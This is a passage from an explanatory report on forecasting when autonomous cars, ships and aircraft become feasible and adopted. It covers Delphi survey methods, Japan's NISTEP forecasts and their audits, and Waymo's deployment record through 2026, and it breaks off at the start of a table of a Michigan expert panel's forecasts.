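# Forecasting when autonomous systems become feasible and when they are adopted

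## What "feasible" and "deployed" mean, and how experts are polled

Technology forecasting means estimating when a machine or method will become possible and how soon people will use it. Governments and companies have asked expert panels such questions for more than half a century. For systems that act without a human operator, such as cars, ships, aircraft and, more recently, AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction), they often ask both when the technology will work and when it will be in ordinary use.

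The two dates can be decades apart, as automatic landing shows. On 9 January 1969 an Air Inter Caravelle flying from Lyon to Paris became the first airliner to land in commercial service in visibility too poor for a manual landing, according to Airbus' *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001). Airliners have been able to do this ever since, but they still carry two pilots. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires airlines to use at least two, and CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US rules, showed the same wording in February 2026.

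### From prototype to ordinary use

Several steps separate a working prototype from ordinary use, and a forecast can refer to any of them. The table defines each step so that a reader with the right document can tell whether it has happened.

| Step | It has happened when | What would settle the matter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | The system does the task once, under conditions its makers chose | A dated, witnessed trial |
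| Technical feasibility | The system can do the task to the stated standard somewhere, whether or not anyone sells or uses it | Test results set against the standard |
| Permission | An authority allows the operation, for a named operator, place and set of conditions | The approval and its conditions |
| First service | Regular operation begins for paying or ordinary users, with no person on board or on constant watch as backup | Open booking or a timetable, and the operator's staffing rules |
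| Profitable service | Income covers the full cost of the service, remote staff included, for a stated period without subsidy | The operator's accounts |
| Wide adoption | The share of possible users, vehicles or tasks that use the system passes a stated figure | A count of users, and a count of possible users |

Adoption is that share at any given time, and diffusion is the process by which it rises. The deployment lag is the time between technical feasibility and a specified level of use, so its length depends on whether that level is, for example, a first service or half of all vehicles.

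Automatic landing went through these steps unevenly. Two US Army captains and a civilian engineer demonstrated it on 23 August 1937, when their transport aircraft followed radio beacons down to a field in Ohio without help from the crew. Air & Space's *The First Autolanding* describes this as the first known success, but the Army did not take the idea further. British regulators later set a standard for technical feasibility, which Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* reports as a risk of fatal accident below one in ten million landings. In France, flight tests began in 1962, permission came in November 1968, and the Caravelle's landing followed two months later. Permission depends on the aircraft, the airfield, the crew and the operator each qualifying, so an approved aircraft cannot use its system in bad weather at an unapproved runway. Airliners have never reached first service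 in the table's strict sense, because pilots supervise every landing.

Authorities certified the landing system of the VC10, a British long-haul jet, for moderately poor visibility in 1969, but British Airways removed it four years later. The equipment kept disconnecting itself for no good reason, and the aircraft mostly flew to places in Africa and Asia where fog was rare. Lumsden thinks the low use was almost certainly one of the main reasons for the removal. The Trident, a short-haul jet with a system from the same period, served foggy European cities and used its system far more often.

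Even the date of the "first" automatic landing with passengers depends on what you count. Air & Space gives 1965, for the Trident. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a trade notice, reports a partly automatic landing at Heathrow on 10 June with eighty passengers, in which "Autoflare" controlled only the aircraft's pitch in the last moments while the pilot still steered left and right. Lumsden gives 1967 for a VC10 that made its airline's first scheduled automatic landing, and Airbus gives 1969 for the first one in very bad visibility.

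"Driverless taxi" can also refer to several different milestones. Google's car project, later renamed Waymo, demonstrated the technology in 2015 by giving a blind man a ride alone on public roads in Austin, Texas. Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix, Arizona, in December 2018, but usually with an employee behind the wheel. First service came in October 2020, when Waymo opened rides there with nobody in the driver's seat to the general public. California gave it permission to charge for such rides across San Francisco at any hour in August 2023, almost three years after first service in Arizona. If the term means a tenth of all taxi trips, no large country is close. Someone who forecast driverless taxis "by 2018" and someone who forecast them "not before 2023" could therefore each cite an event to support their forecast.

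### Levels of automation

For cars, most forecasters use a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving systems by who does the "dynamic driving task". This is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, excluding strategic decisions such as where to go, according to the definition quoted by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2018).

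- **Level 0, no automation.** The person does all of the driving, whatever warnings the car gives.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The system handles steering or speed, and the person does the rest.
- **Level 2, partial automation.** The system handles both, while the person watches the road throughout.
- **Level 3, conditional automation.** The system does the whole task under stated conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it signals.
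- **Level 4, high automation.** The system does the whole task and copes with its own failures, within limits of place, weather or speed. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain.
- **Level 5, full automation.** The same, without the limits.

A driving automation level describes the roles the driver and the system are designed to play, not how well they perform. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control still counts as the driver, and no level implies a particular accident rate. A Level 4 system's operating domain can be any size, so a shuttle that circles one campus at walking pace qualifies. A forecast of "Level 4 vehicles by 2030" could therefore come true on a single private road, which is probably not what most people who make or read such a forecast have in mind.

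The 2021 revision also added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving." An interview in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists this among the more important changes. In remote assistance, a person advises a car that has met a situation it cannot handle. In remote driving, a person drives the car from elsewhere, so an empty driver's seat does not raise the car's automation level.

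Shipping uses a different convention. *On the Future of Maritime Transport*, by Hult, Praetorius and Sandberg, reproduces the four degrees of autonomy that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, proposed in 2018: a crewed ship with some automated functions, a remotely controlled ship with seafarers aboard, a remotely controlled ship without them, and a ship that makes its own decisions. One ship may use several degrees on the same voyage, so they don't form a hierarchy. Because remote control counts as a degree of autonomy, a forecast of "autonomous ships" can come true while a person ashore does the steering. The companies that certify ships have their own scales. Level five means full autonomy on DNV GL's scale but is one level below it on Lloyd's Register's. Hult and colleagues doubt that forecasters should ask when the technology will be mature, and would instead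 ask when shipowners will be ready to invest in unmanned ships.

For airliners, the argument is about the number of pilots. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has studied two arrangements: one pilot at the controls during the cruise and, at a later stage, one pilot for the whole flight. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two with today's cockpits. Both arrangements keep a pilot on board, so neither would count as first service for a pilotless airliner.

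### How a Delphi survey works

Many long-range forecasts of when autonomous systems will become feasible or be adopted come from Delphi surveys, in which the same experts answer an anonymous questionnaire at least twice and see the group's answers in between. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method for forecasting. Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, and *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions* (Yokoo, 2011) describes how the survey works.

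The organisers first write the topics, each a short statement of something that might happen, and choose the panel. Much depends on who is chosen, because people who build a technology and people who would have to buy it may know different things about its future. Some experts also decline or drop out. When Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the method to rank research questions about AI forecasting in *Forecasting AI Progress*, they invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 finished the second round.

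In the first round, each expert gives a year for each topic. The organisers sort the answers from earliest to latest and find the median, which is the middle answer, and the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half. In the second round, the experts see these figures and may keep or change their answers. The organisers then publish the second-round median as the forecast year, usually with the quartiles.

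Suppose seven experts consider an invented topic: "A company in this country carries paying passengers every day for a year in cars with nobody at the wheel."

| Expert | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2028 | 2028 |
| B | 2030 | 2032 |
| C | 2032 | 2033 |
| D | 2035 | 2035 |
| E | 2038 | 2036 |
| F | 2045 | 2040 |
| G | 2060 | 2060 |
| **Median (fourth answer)** | **2035** | **2035** |
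| **Quartiles (second and sixth answers)** | **2030 and 2045** | **2032 and 2040** |

The median has not moved, but the middle half of the forecasts now spans eight years instead of fifteen. The panel looks more certain, even though nobody learned anything about cars between the rounds. The only new information B, C, E and F had was one another's opinions. Yokoo explains convergence as some respondents moving to the mainstream view.

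An expert on sensors who knows little about insurance has good reason to move towards the group's answer. A narrower spread can mean that the panel has pooled what its members knew separately, or that people moved because they dislike standing alone. The figures look the same in both cases, so some Delphi surveys ask people with outlying answers to give their reasons. If the service in the example reached its full year in 2031, that date would fall inside the first-round range but outside the second-round range.

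The quartiles measure how much the experts disagree, not how uncertain each expert is, though they are also easy to misread as a margin of error. If seven experts all answer "2035, give or take twenty years", the spread is zero.

The median also has a weakness: it ignores how far away the outlying answers are. If G had written "never", the forecast would still be 2035. It would also be 2035 if A had inside knowledge of a working fleet. Yokoo gives the example of cloning from an animal's body cells. In Japan's 1997 survey, the experts' median forecast for doing this in livestock was 2015, but the announcement of Dolly the sheep came just after they had answered. The median did not show whether any respondents had seen it coming.

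### When a forecast can be scored

A realization audit checks which forecasts in an old survey came true. When Japanese panels audited their country's first five surveys, they sorted topics into "fully realized", "partially realized" and "not realized". They did not compare the forecast years with the actual ones because, according to Yokoo, nobody could determine when some of the topics had been realized.

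The wording of the topics was much of the problem. One topic from 1987 described a system for exchanging second-hand goods coming into "widespread use" across the nation by 1994, but gave no figure for "widespread." A topic from 1992 was easier to check: the average five-year survival rate for all cancers would exceed 70 percent by 2003, up from 50 percent at the time. But it also attributed the increase to a widespread system for early detection and better public knowledge, so if new drugs had raised the rate instead, an auditor would have had to decide whether the topic had come true.

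Gruetzemacher and colleagues say a forecasting target needs to be well specified and open to unambiguous evaluation. For autonomous systems, that means specifying an event, a place, a threshold and a date. "Driverless taxis will be common by 2030" specifies only the date. A version that two strangers would score the same way might be "By 31 December 2030, companies will have been carrying paying members of the public in at least ten EU cities for twelve months, in cars with only passengers inside and nobody constantly watching any one car remotely." The event is first service as the table defines it, the place is the EU, and the threshold is ten cities for a year. Without the clause about constant watching, a company with one remote driver per car would qualify.

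A single median year is hard to score, even when the topic is well defined. If a panel's median is 2035 and the event happens in 2037, whether the forecast was good is a matter of judgment. A batch of topics is easier to score. If the panels leaned neither early nor late, then of a hundred topics whose median years have passed, about half should have happened by their median years.

Asking for both dates in the same survey also helps because it gives a forecast of the lag between them. Japan's ninth survey did this for a drug that stops cancer from spreading through the body. The panel expected the technique by 2023 and general clinical use by 2032, a deployment lag of nine years.

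## National technology surveys and how their forecasts turned out

By 2019, the survey run by Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government research body, collected forecasts of both when each topic would become feasible and when it would be adopted. Several topics were about cars, ships and aircraft that operate without a crew. Those forecasts appear in *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the preliminary report on the eleventh round.

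Committees with 74 members wrote 702 topics in seven fields, looking as far ahead as 2050. In February and March 2019, 6,697 experts filled in an online questionnaire. In May and June, 5,352 filled it in again after seeing the first results.

### The dates for cars, ships and aircraft

NISTEP calls the two dates technical realization and social realization. Technical realization means that, somewhere in the world, the technology performs as intended or laboratory researchers can see how to make it do so. Social realization means that people in Japan can use the technology as a product or service or, for some topics, that its use has spread.

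The definitions of technical feasibility and social realization do not quite match the steps between a prototype and ordinary use. A promising laboratory result does not count as technical feasibility, and social realization can mean either first service or wide adoption, depending on how a respondent reads the topic. Respondents date technical feasibility for the whole world but social realization only for Japan, so the gap between the two dates also includes any time Japan lags behind the leading country.

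| Topic | Experts answering | Technical realization, anywhere | Social realization, Japan | Wanted legal change for social realization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 4 transport service in cities | 62 | 2025 | 2029 | 85% |
| Level 5 driving | 59 | 2030 | 2034 | 85% |
| Uncrewed, self-navigating merchant ships | 58 | 2027 | 2031 | 69% |
| Pilotless airliners | 54 | 2028 | 2032 | 69% |
| Drones or flying cars that carry people in cities | 59 | 2029 | 2033 | 80% |

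The dates are the medians of the experts' answers. The last column comes from a question about what each technology would need, for which experts could choose any number of measures. They chose legal change most often for all five technologies. Support for action on ethical and social questions varied more between technologies, at about 60 percent of experts for driving, 24 percent for airliners and 19 percent for ships.

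The field covering cities, construction and transport had 477 respondents, the fewest of the seven fields, and 80 percent of them worked mainly in research and development. Another figure shows that 24 percent came from companies or other organisations outside universities and public institutes. So most of the people who estimated when shipowners or airlines would start using these machines were not prospective buyers.

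In the first row of the table, NISTEP describes a service in which the system does all the driving and a driver responds properly when the system asks for intervention. That is Level 3 on SAE's scale, although the topic is labelled Level 4. An auditor in 2029 will have to decide whether the experts meant taxis with a driver ready to take over, as in the description, or taxis with empty driver's seats, which would fit the label.

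NISTEP has since run a twelfth survey, between 2022 and 2024. It published the Delphi results in May 2025, according to Kurogi (2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査*.

### Why the gap is always four years

In every row of the table, social realization comes four years after technical realization. City taxi services, cargo ships and airliners have different regulators and service lives and very different costs, so it would be odd if they all needed the same four years. The experts may have known of a reason for the lags to be similar, or they may have given four or five years as a default answer to how long an invention takes to reach the public.

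There is some evidence that the forecasts reflected knowledge, because the panel expected autonomous vehicles to take longer than most new transport technology to reach the public. Across the survey's 25 transport topics, the gap between the two dates runs from zero to five years, with a median of three. The experts gave 2025 for both dates for a system that saves energy by coordinating when trains brake and accelerate, and 2026 and 2029 for driverless trains on lines with level crossings. Only eight topics have a gap of four years or more, including the five in the table.

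But the lengths of the gaps do not match the obstacles the same experts named. For a small electric vehicle about as wide as a pedestrian, 77 percent wanted legal change, and the gap is one year. For collecting fares by face recognition, 78 percent wanted it, and the gap is two years. For supersonic airliners, only 36 percent saw a need for new law, yet the gap is five years. The experts may have thought some laws would pass quickly, but if they had based the gaps on the obstacles, the gaps for airliners and taxis would probably differ at least somewhat.

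The questionnaire's format also made the answers more alike. In 2019 the experts ticked a five-year band such as 2026–2030 or 2031–2035, or one of a few other answers such as "will not be realized", instead of writing down a year. NISTEP must therefore have estimated the single years in the table from the number of ticks in each band. If two experts both expect a technology to work in 2028, but one expects it to reach the public three years later and the other seven, they tick the same two bands.

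The tenth survey, in 2014, let experts choose any year, and many still put the two dates five years apart. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, analysed about 16,500 pairs of dates from experts in all fields who answered both rounds. In the first round, the two dates were exactly five years apart in 30 percent of the pairs, the same in 28 percent, ten years apart in 12 percent and four years apart in only 3 percent.

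In the second round, the number of five-year gaps in individual answers rose from about 4,950 to 5,250, while gaps of zero and ten years both became less common. But slightly fewer topics had a five-year gap between their medians after the second round than before it. So individual respondents clearly tended to choose five-year gaps, but the second round did not create that tendency.

The longest gap forecast between feasibility and adoption for any of the 702 topics in 2019 was nine years, for construction in space and on the Moon and Mars. These forecasts do not allow for a case like automatic landing, which airliners have used since the 1960s while still carrying two pilots. The experts most likely knew that autonomous vehicles would be slower than average to reach the public, and expressed this with the nearest familiar number. Their four-year figure is therefore weak evidence of how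 long any one of these vehicles will take.

### What the second round does to the dates

The 2014 survey, which covered 932 topics, also shows what happens when experts see one another's answers. In September 4,309 experts answered, and in October 1,933 of them answered again. Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds using all respondents, and then using only those who took part in both. They also compared the experts who stayed with those who dropped out.

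Most people who answered twice did not change their minds. They left 85 percent of their dates for technical realization and 82 percent of their dates for social realization as they were. Those who did move mostly moved towards the most common answer:

| | Unchanged | Moved towards the most common answer | Moved away from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical realization | 85% | 11% | 5% |
| Social realization | 82% | 13% | 5% |

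People who had given early dates moved them later, and those who had given late dates moved them earlier, often by five or ten years. They again favored round numbers. Among experts who first answered 2020 for technical realization and then chose a later year, the most common new answer was 2025.

Across all answers, the median year for technical realization became later in 22 percent of topics, usually by two or three years, and earlier in 6 percent, counting only shifts of more than a year. For social realization, it became later in 25 percent and earlier in 6 percent. The spread between the quartiles narrowed in 41 percent of topics for technical realization and in 57 percent for social realization. Yokoo and Koshiba note that medians had also moved later in previous Japanese surveys, and they describe first-round results as slightly optimistic.

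Part of this shift came from a change in who responded, because many people dropped out between rounds. Among those who took part in both, only 16 percent of the medians for technical realization moved later and 8 percent moved earlier. In 2014 only 45 percent of first-round respondents returned, compared with more than 80 percent in previous surveys and 80 percent in 2019.

In about half of the topics, the first-round median dates for technical realization differed by more than a year between the people who left and the people who stayed, and those who stayed tended to give later dates. Much of this difference is probably chance, since each group gave only about thirty answers per topic and the differences were statistically significant in only about one topic in ten. Still, a forecast is less reliable if it depends on who has time to answer a second questionnaire.

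The treatment of doubters also affects the median. In 2014, the forecast was the median of the years given by experts who answered that a topic "will be realized", so answers of "will not be realized" or "don't know" had no effect on the date. In the invented panel of seven, an answer of "never" counted as a late date and left the first-round median at 2035. If the two experts with the latest dates both answered "never" and the organisers left them out, the median of the remaining five would be 2032. A technology that many experts doubt can therefore get an earlier date than one they all expect.

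Experts who were undecided in the first round may also explain part of why the median forecast moved later in the second. About 12 percent of the experts who first answered "don't know" on technical realization switched to "will be realized" in the second round, which required them to give a year. If undecided people tend to choose later years, their answers would push the median back even if no one else changed their date.

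Researchers disagree about whether convergence improves a forecast. People who are unsure of an answer use the group's average as an anchor, while experts who have already defended an estimate in lectures or to a company board have reasons to keep it, whatever the average is. *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology* (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) reviews the research and concludes that pressure to conform plays a decisive part in reaching consensus, alongside the sharing of information. It also reports that methods in which a group interacts do better than separate individual judgements, but that Delphi is no more exact than other group methods.

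The median forecast missed high-temperature superconductors as well as Dolly the sheep. Yokoo and Koshiba give the example of the survey that ran a few months before the superconductors were discovered in 1986. Some respondents' comments suggested an early breakthrough, but the median did not reflect them. Partly for this reason, NISTEP used the first-round answers as its main result in 2014.

### Whether specialists are too optimistic

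Kuwahara and colleagues warn against surveying only the people who know a technology best, because specialists working on a development often give rather optimistic estimates. Their rule is to also include well-informed people who are not active in the area.

Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*. They analysed the fifth Japanese survey, which had mixed specialists with people who knew less about the subject, and found that expert-only panels would make the results more reliable.

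Both can be right, because a reliable forecast need not be accurate. Kondo and Hiromatsu published five years after a survey that mostly forecast events much further ahead, so they could not have checked many of the dates against what happened. A panel of specialists may well give answers that are more consistent but systematically too early.

In the 2014 survey, experts who rated their knowledge of the topic as high gave 16 percent of the answers from people who left after the first round and 12 percent of the answers from those who stayed. The people who left also tended to give earlier dates. Kuwahara and colleagues would predict this pattern, but the survey is a weak test because the difference in expertise is small and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

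Germany copied the Japanese method in the early 1990s and published its own survey in 1993. Kuwahara and colleagues found that experts in the two countries broadly agreed on when things would happen but differed on individual topics. Surveying a second country doesn't remove shared biases, though, because specialists in both countries attend the same conferences and read the same journals.

Some of the Japanese forecasts were also too late. Yokoo reports that when panels checked the first five surveys, 20 to 30 percent of the topics with forecast dates still in the future had already come true at least in part. In the 1992 survey, experts placed 46 life sciences topics after 2010, but the auditors judged that 29 of them had happened, fully or partly, by the end of 2009. Experts also expected many energy and space topics to take a long time, and only one or two of those came early. Experts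 are therefore not uniformly over-optimistic, and adding the same number of years to every forecast would not correct their errors.

### What the audits found

According to Yokoo, about 70 percent of the topics in Japan's surveys from 1971 to 1992 came true at least in part. Each survey had between 644 and 1,149 topics. For the 2009 audit, twelve panels of experts graded the topics and gave reasons for the failures.

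The auditors did not check the dates, so the 70 percent includes every predicted development that happened before the audit, however late. For example, a development predicted for 1983 that arrived in 2008 would count as realized.

A breakdown of the results comes from the Institute for Future Engineering, a Japanese research foundation. Its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* shows how each survey looked about twenty years on:

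| Survey | Year of audit | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of fully realized topics fell with each survey, from 28 percent to 10 percent. The institute suggests that this was because the topics had changed. Later surveys had more topics about explaining a phenomenon or about a technology coming into widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions and is hard to grade, so auditors often chose "partly realized".

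The change in the mix of topics can account for only some of the fall. The two kinds of topic together made up 20 percent of the 1971 survey and 33 percent of the 1992 survey. Even if none of them had ever come fully true, this change would have lowered the share of topics that came fully true from 28 percent to about 23 or 24 percent.

A bigger change was that the experts were looking further ahead. Topics they expected in the near term made up 24 percent of the 1971 survey but only 2 percent of the 1992 survey. Yokoo found that topics with early forecast dates were generally more likely to come true, so the later surveys were probably harder. The falling share of topics that came true is therefore not good evidence that Japanese experts became worse at forecasting.

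How accurate the panels' forecasts look depends almost entirely on how "partly realized" topics are counted. According to Yokoo, forecast dates normally lay 15 to 20 years after the survey, so most of them should have passed by the time of a twenty-year audit. If the panels had no bias toward early or late dates, somewhat more than half of their topics should have happened by then. Only 10 to 28 percent were fully realized, which makes the experts look far too optimistic. Including partly realized topics raises the share to between 64 and 84 percent, which makes them look about right or even a little cautious.

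The auditors applied "partly realized" generously, both to topics of which only some elements had happened and to topics that had come true from some points of view but not others. One topic in the 1992 survey was that human efforts would help to bring the Earth's heat budget into balance by 2016. The auditors judged it partly realized at the end of 2009, when the planet was still warming. All thirteen topics that Yokoo lists as arriving more than five years early were only partly realized. For forecasting deployment, the count of fully realized topics is probably the better guide, because a driverless taxi service that is only partly realized is usually a pilot project.

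A second audit covered the surveys of the 1990s. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), which NISTEP commissioned, examined 1,449 topics from the sixth and seventh surveys and 147 from the fifth that the previous auditors had graded as unrealized. The researchers first looked for evidence in press releases and news reports, then put the unclear cases to NISTEP's network of experts, and finally took the results to panels of specialists. About 70 percent of the 1,596 topics were fully or partly realized, almost the same figure as in the first audit. NISTEP published its own report on the subject, *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023), in August 2023.

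The 70 percent figure looks stable across two audits that covered different topics, the second using a more careful method, but the grade that makes it so high is the hardest to define precisely.

### Why transport did badly

Transport and energy had some of the lowest realization rates in Yokoo's audit. Rates were relatively high in fields close to everyday life, such as health care, security and the environment, and information technology had a high share of fully realized topics.

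Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and in medicine it accounted for more than 75 percent of failures. In transport, energy, construction and space, the panels often blamed cost as well, sometimes as the main reason. In the first two surveys, many failures came from social problems or a lack of demand.

For about 30 percent of the failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, the auditors found that another technology had already met the same need. For example, the 1992 survey forecast that car navigation devices using an optical-fibre gyrocompass would be in wide use by 2004. Drivers did get navigation devices, but most of these found their position by satellite. The experts correctly predicted the need, but the topic counts as a failure because it specified the gyrocompass.

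Similarly, expert panels forecast large amorphous silicon solar cells that would convert more than 20 percent of sunlight into electricity, first for 1998 and then for 2004. By the ninth survey, the organisers had stopped naming the material. A topic such as "Level 4 taxis using laser sensors" would also risk specifying the wrong technology.

### The traffic system that was always about fifteen years away

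Road traffic control has been a topic since the first Japanese survey. In 1971 the experts imagined a system that would use coordinated signals and route guidance to keep traffic flowing through a whole city. The forecast then changed from one survey to the next.

| Survey | What the experts were to date | Forecast year | Years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | A comprehensive system in cities of over a million people | 1983 | 12 |
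| 1977 | The same | 1996 | 19 |
| 1982 | Wide use in cities of over half a million people | 1997 | 15 |
| 1987 | Wide use of a system that tracks vehicles and optimises flow | 1998 | 11 |
| 1992 | The same | 2003 | 11 |

Between 1971 and 1992, the forecast date became 20 years later, so by the experts' own estimates the system was only about one year closer in 1992 than it had been in 1971. The change between the first two surveys is the most informative because the wording stayed the same. The expected date became 13 years later in the six years between them.

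Judging whether the system had been realized was no easier than forecasting it. Yokoo writes that it had still not been realized around 2010, but also lists the 1982 version as partly realized. Both assessments are defensible, because many cities had centres that monitored traffic and adjusted the signals, but none had the uniform, smooth flow described in the topic.

The question then changed. Up to the seventh survey, in 2001, the topics were about measuring traffic and controlling its flow. In the eighth, in 2005, the organisers asked about managing demand and allowing for how drivers respond. By the ninth, they had split the single system into several smaller topics, such as engines that work in step with traffic signals, working at home, and automated driving to fit more cars onto expressways. These topics replaced the original forecast, and nobody ever announced that it had failed.

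Forecasts for cancer treatment also kept moving later. The 1977 survey forecast that practical techniques to stop a cancer from spreading would exist by 1993. By 1992 the forecast date was 2007 in one field's list and 2011 in another's, and in the ninth survey it was 2023.

Postponements like these are useful evidence because they show a bias without anyone having to decide when the event took place. If the experts had given unbiased median estimates each time, new information should have moved the date earlier about as often as later. For these two topics, the date only moved later. They are a poor sample of all the topics, though, because Yokoo picked them as examples of things that had not happened, and topics that come true early drop out of later surveys.

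### Audits outside the Japanese surveys

The inventors of the Delphi method left little record to check. RAND first tried the method in 1948, to predict the winners of horse races, and Kuwahara and colleagues note that there is no record of how well it did. RAND's later studies were secret because of their military subjects, and the first publications appeared only in 1963.

The most direct figure for transport comes from HSE University in Moscow, which reports that its researchers checked the sector's technology forecasts from the past fifty years and found an average accuracy of no more than 25 percent, with aviation and rail the lowest. The researchers attribute this to the limits of the forecasting method and the complexity of the sector. The 70 percent from Japan is not directly comparable, because it covers all fields and includes partial realization. HSE's figure is much closer to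 the 10 to 28 percent of Japanese topics that were fully realized after twenty years.

Military forecasts have been much more accurate. *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* assesses forecasts that experts made in the 1990s for the year 2020 and reports an average accuracy of 0.76. It also finds large differences between forecasts about gathering and processing information and forecasts about physical effects. The Japanese audits also show a divide between information technology and fields such as transport and energy. An autonomous ship or aircraft belongs to both groups, since its software processes information and its hull or wings have to withstand physical conditions.

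The 0.76 should be read with the same caution as the Japanese 70 percent. The assessors report that 89 percent of the forecasts named a direction of research that had materialized or still looked promising in 2020, but an expert can name the right direction and still be wrong about the date by decades.

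## Driverless road vehicles: forecasts and what happened

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers every day, and California's regulator publishes counts of their trips. Forecasts about them are therefore easier to check than forecasts about most topics in the Japanese audits. There is much less data on driverless trucks and private cars.

### Where driverless vehicles run

Waymo opened its service near Phoenix in October 2020 and grew slowly for about three years. It reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In China, Baidu began charging for rides with only passengers on board in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. McKinsey's *Where to next*, a report on its latest survey of industry leaders, gives weekly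 totals of more than 450,000 rides in the US and 250,000 in China.

Counts of the cities Waymo serves differ by source. After Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, Compton (2026) counted 14 cities in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, while Herger (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas at the same time in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*. Opening dates are also ambiguous, because Waymo admitted riders gradually in September and announced on 14 October, in *From the road* (2026), that anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride. A forecast of when San Diego would open could be scored against either month.

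According to Herger, Bloomberg estimates that the fleet has more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix and 300 in Austin. The ten largest local fleets total just over 3,600 cars, more than half of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas.

Hubbard (2026) analysed the Californian regulator's figures for July to September 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week, 50 percent more than a year earlier. That weekly rate was a record, but only about 8 percent above the previous peak in April. Ridership was low enough in July and August that the quarter's total was 3 percent below the previous quarter's.

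Miles grew much faster than rides, so adoption looks faster when measured in miles than in trips. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter, nearly double the total a year earlier, and 47.9 percent of those miles had no rider on board. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that Waymo was sending cars into areas it planned to open.

The cars also still need people. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. This is far from constant supervision, so the service counts as first service, but at the same rate, ten times the miles would require ten times the help.

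Regulators can restrict driverless cars after allowing them. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, halted them for more than two months in 2026, and resumed them at the end of July. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, finding that they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past a police traffic break, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 service areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations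 of its self-driving cars* (2026). By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Its overall safety record is still good. An independent comparison found that its robotaxis crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

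Driverless trucks are years behind driverless taxis. In spring 2025 the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. McKinsey still describes the industry's progress as "first driverless demos".

Private cars with Level 3 systems are on sale in small numbers. Honda leased 100 such cars in Japan from March 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its version in Germany in May 2022. Both systems worked only in slow motorway traffic at first.

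### What share of travel this is

Waymo adds about 50 million driverless miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, by the Federal Highway Administration's count. At that rate, Waymo's share is about 0.006 percent. If its cars run empty as often in other states as in California, its share counting only miles with a rider on board is nearer 0.003 percent.

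California accounts for about two-thirds of Waymo's miles. Even there, driverless cars cover only about 0.04 percent of the roughly 80 billion miles driven each quarter. Someone in San Francisco who sees these cars every day could easily overestimate adoption, while someone in Ohio could easily doubt that the technology works at all.

### The expert panels, from 1997 to 2025

Marchau and van der Heijden ran a Delphi survey between May and October 1997 (*Expert opinions on future developments of driver support systems*, 1997). Over three rounds, they questioned 50 experts from the US, Japan and Europe (Marchau and van der Heijden, *Policy aspects of driver support systems implementation*, 1998). The panel considered how electronic systems that help a driver, rather than replace one, might come into large-scale use. It concluded that the future of these systems was less obvious than people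 often claimed and would depend on technical progress, consumer acceptance and legislation.

That caution is notable because demonstrations at the time were impressive. In August 1997, while the survey was running, an American consortium showed cars driving themselves on a stretch of freeway in San Diego. Anyone who concluded from this that driverless cars would soon be in use would have been wrong by decades.

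The first panel with dates that can be scored is from Michigan. Underwood's *Automated, Connected, and Electric Vehicle Systems* reports when twenty specialists in robotics, cars and transport engineering expected each kind of system to come onto the market. The specialists completed three rounds of questions by 2014.

| System | Median | Middle half of answers | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
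| Slow shuttle in pedestrian areas | 2016 | 2015–2017 | Public trials from 2016, with an attendant on board |
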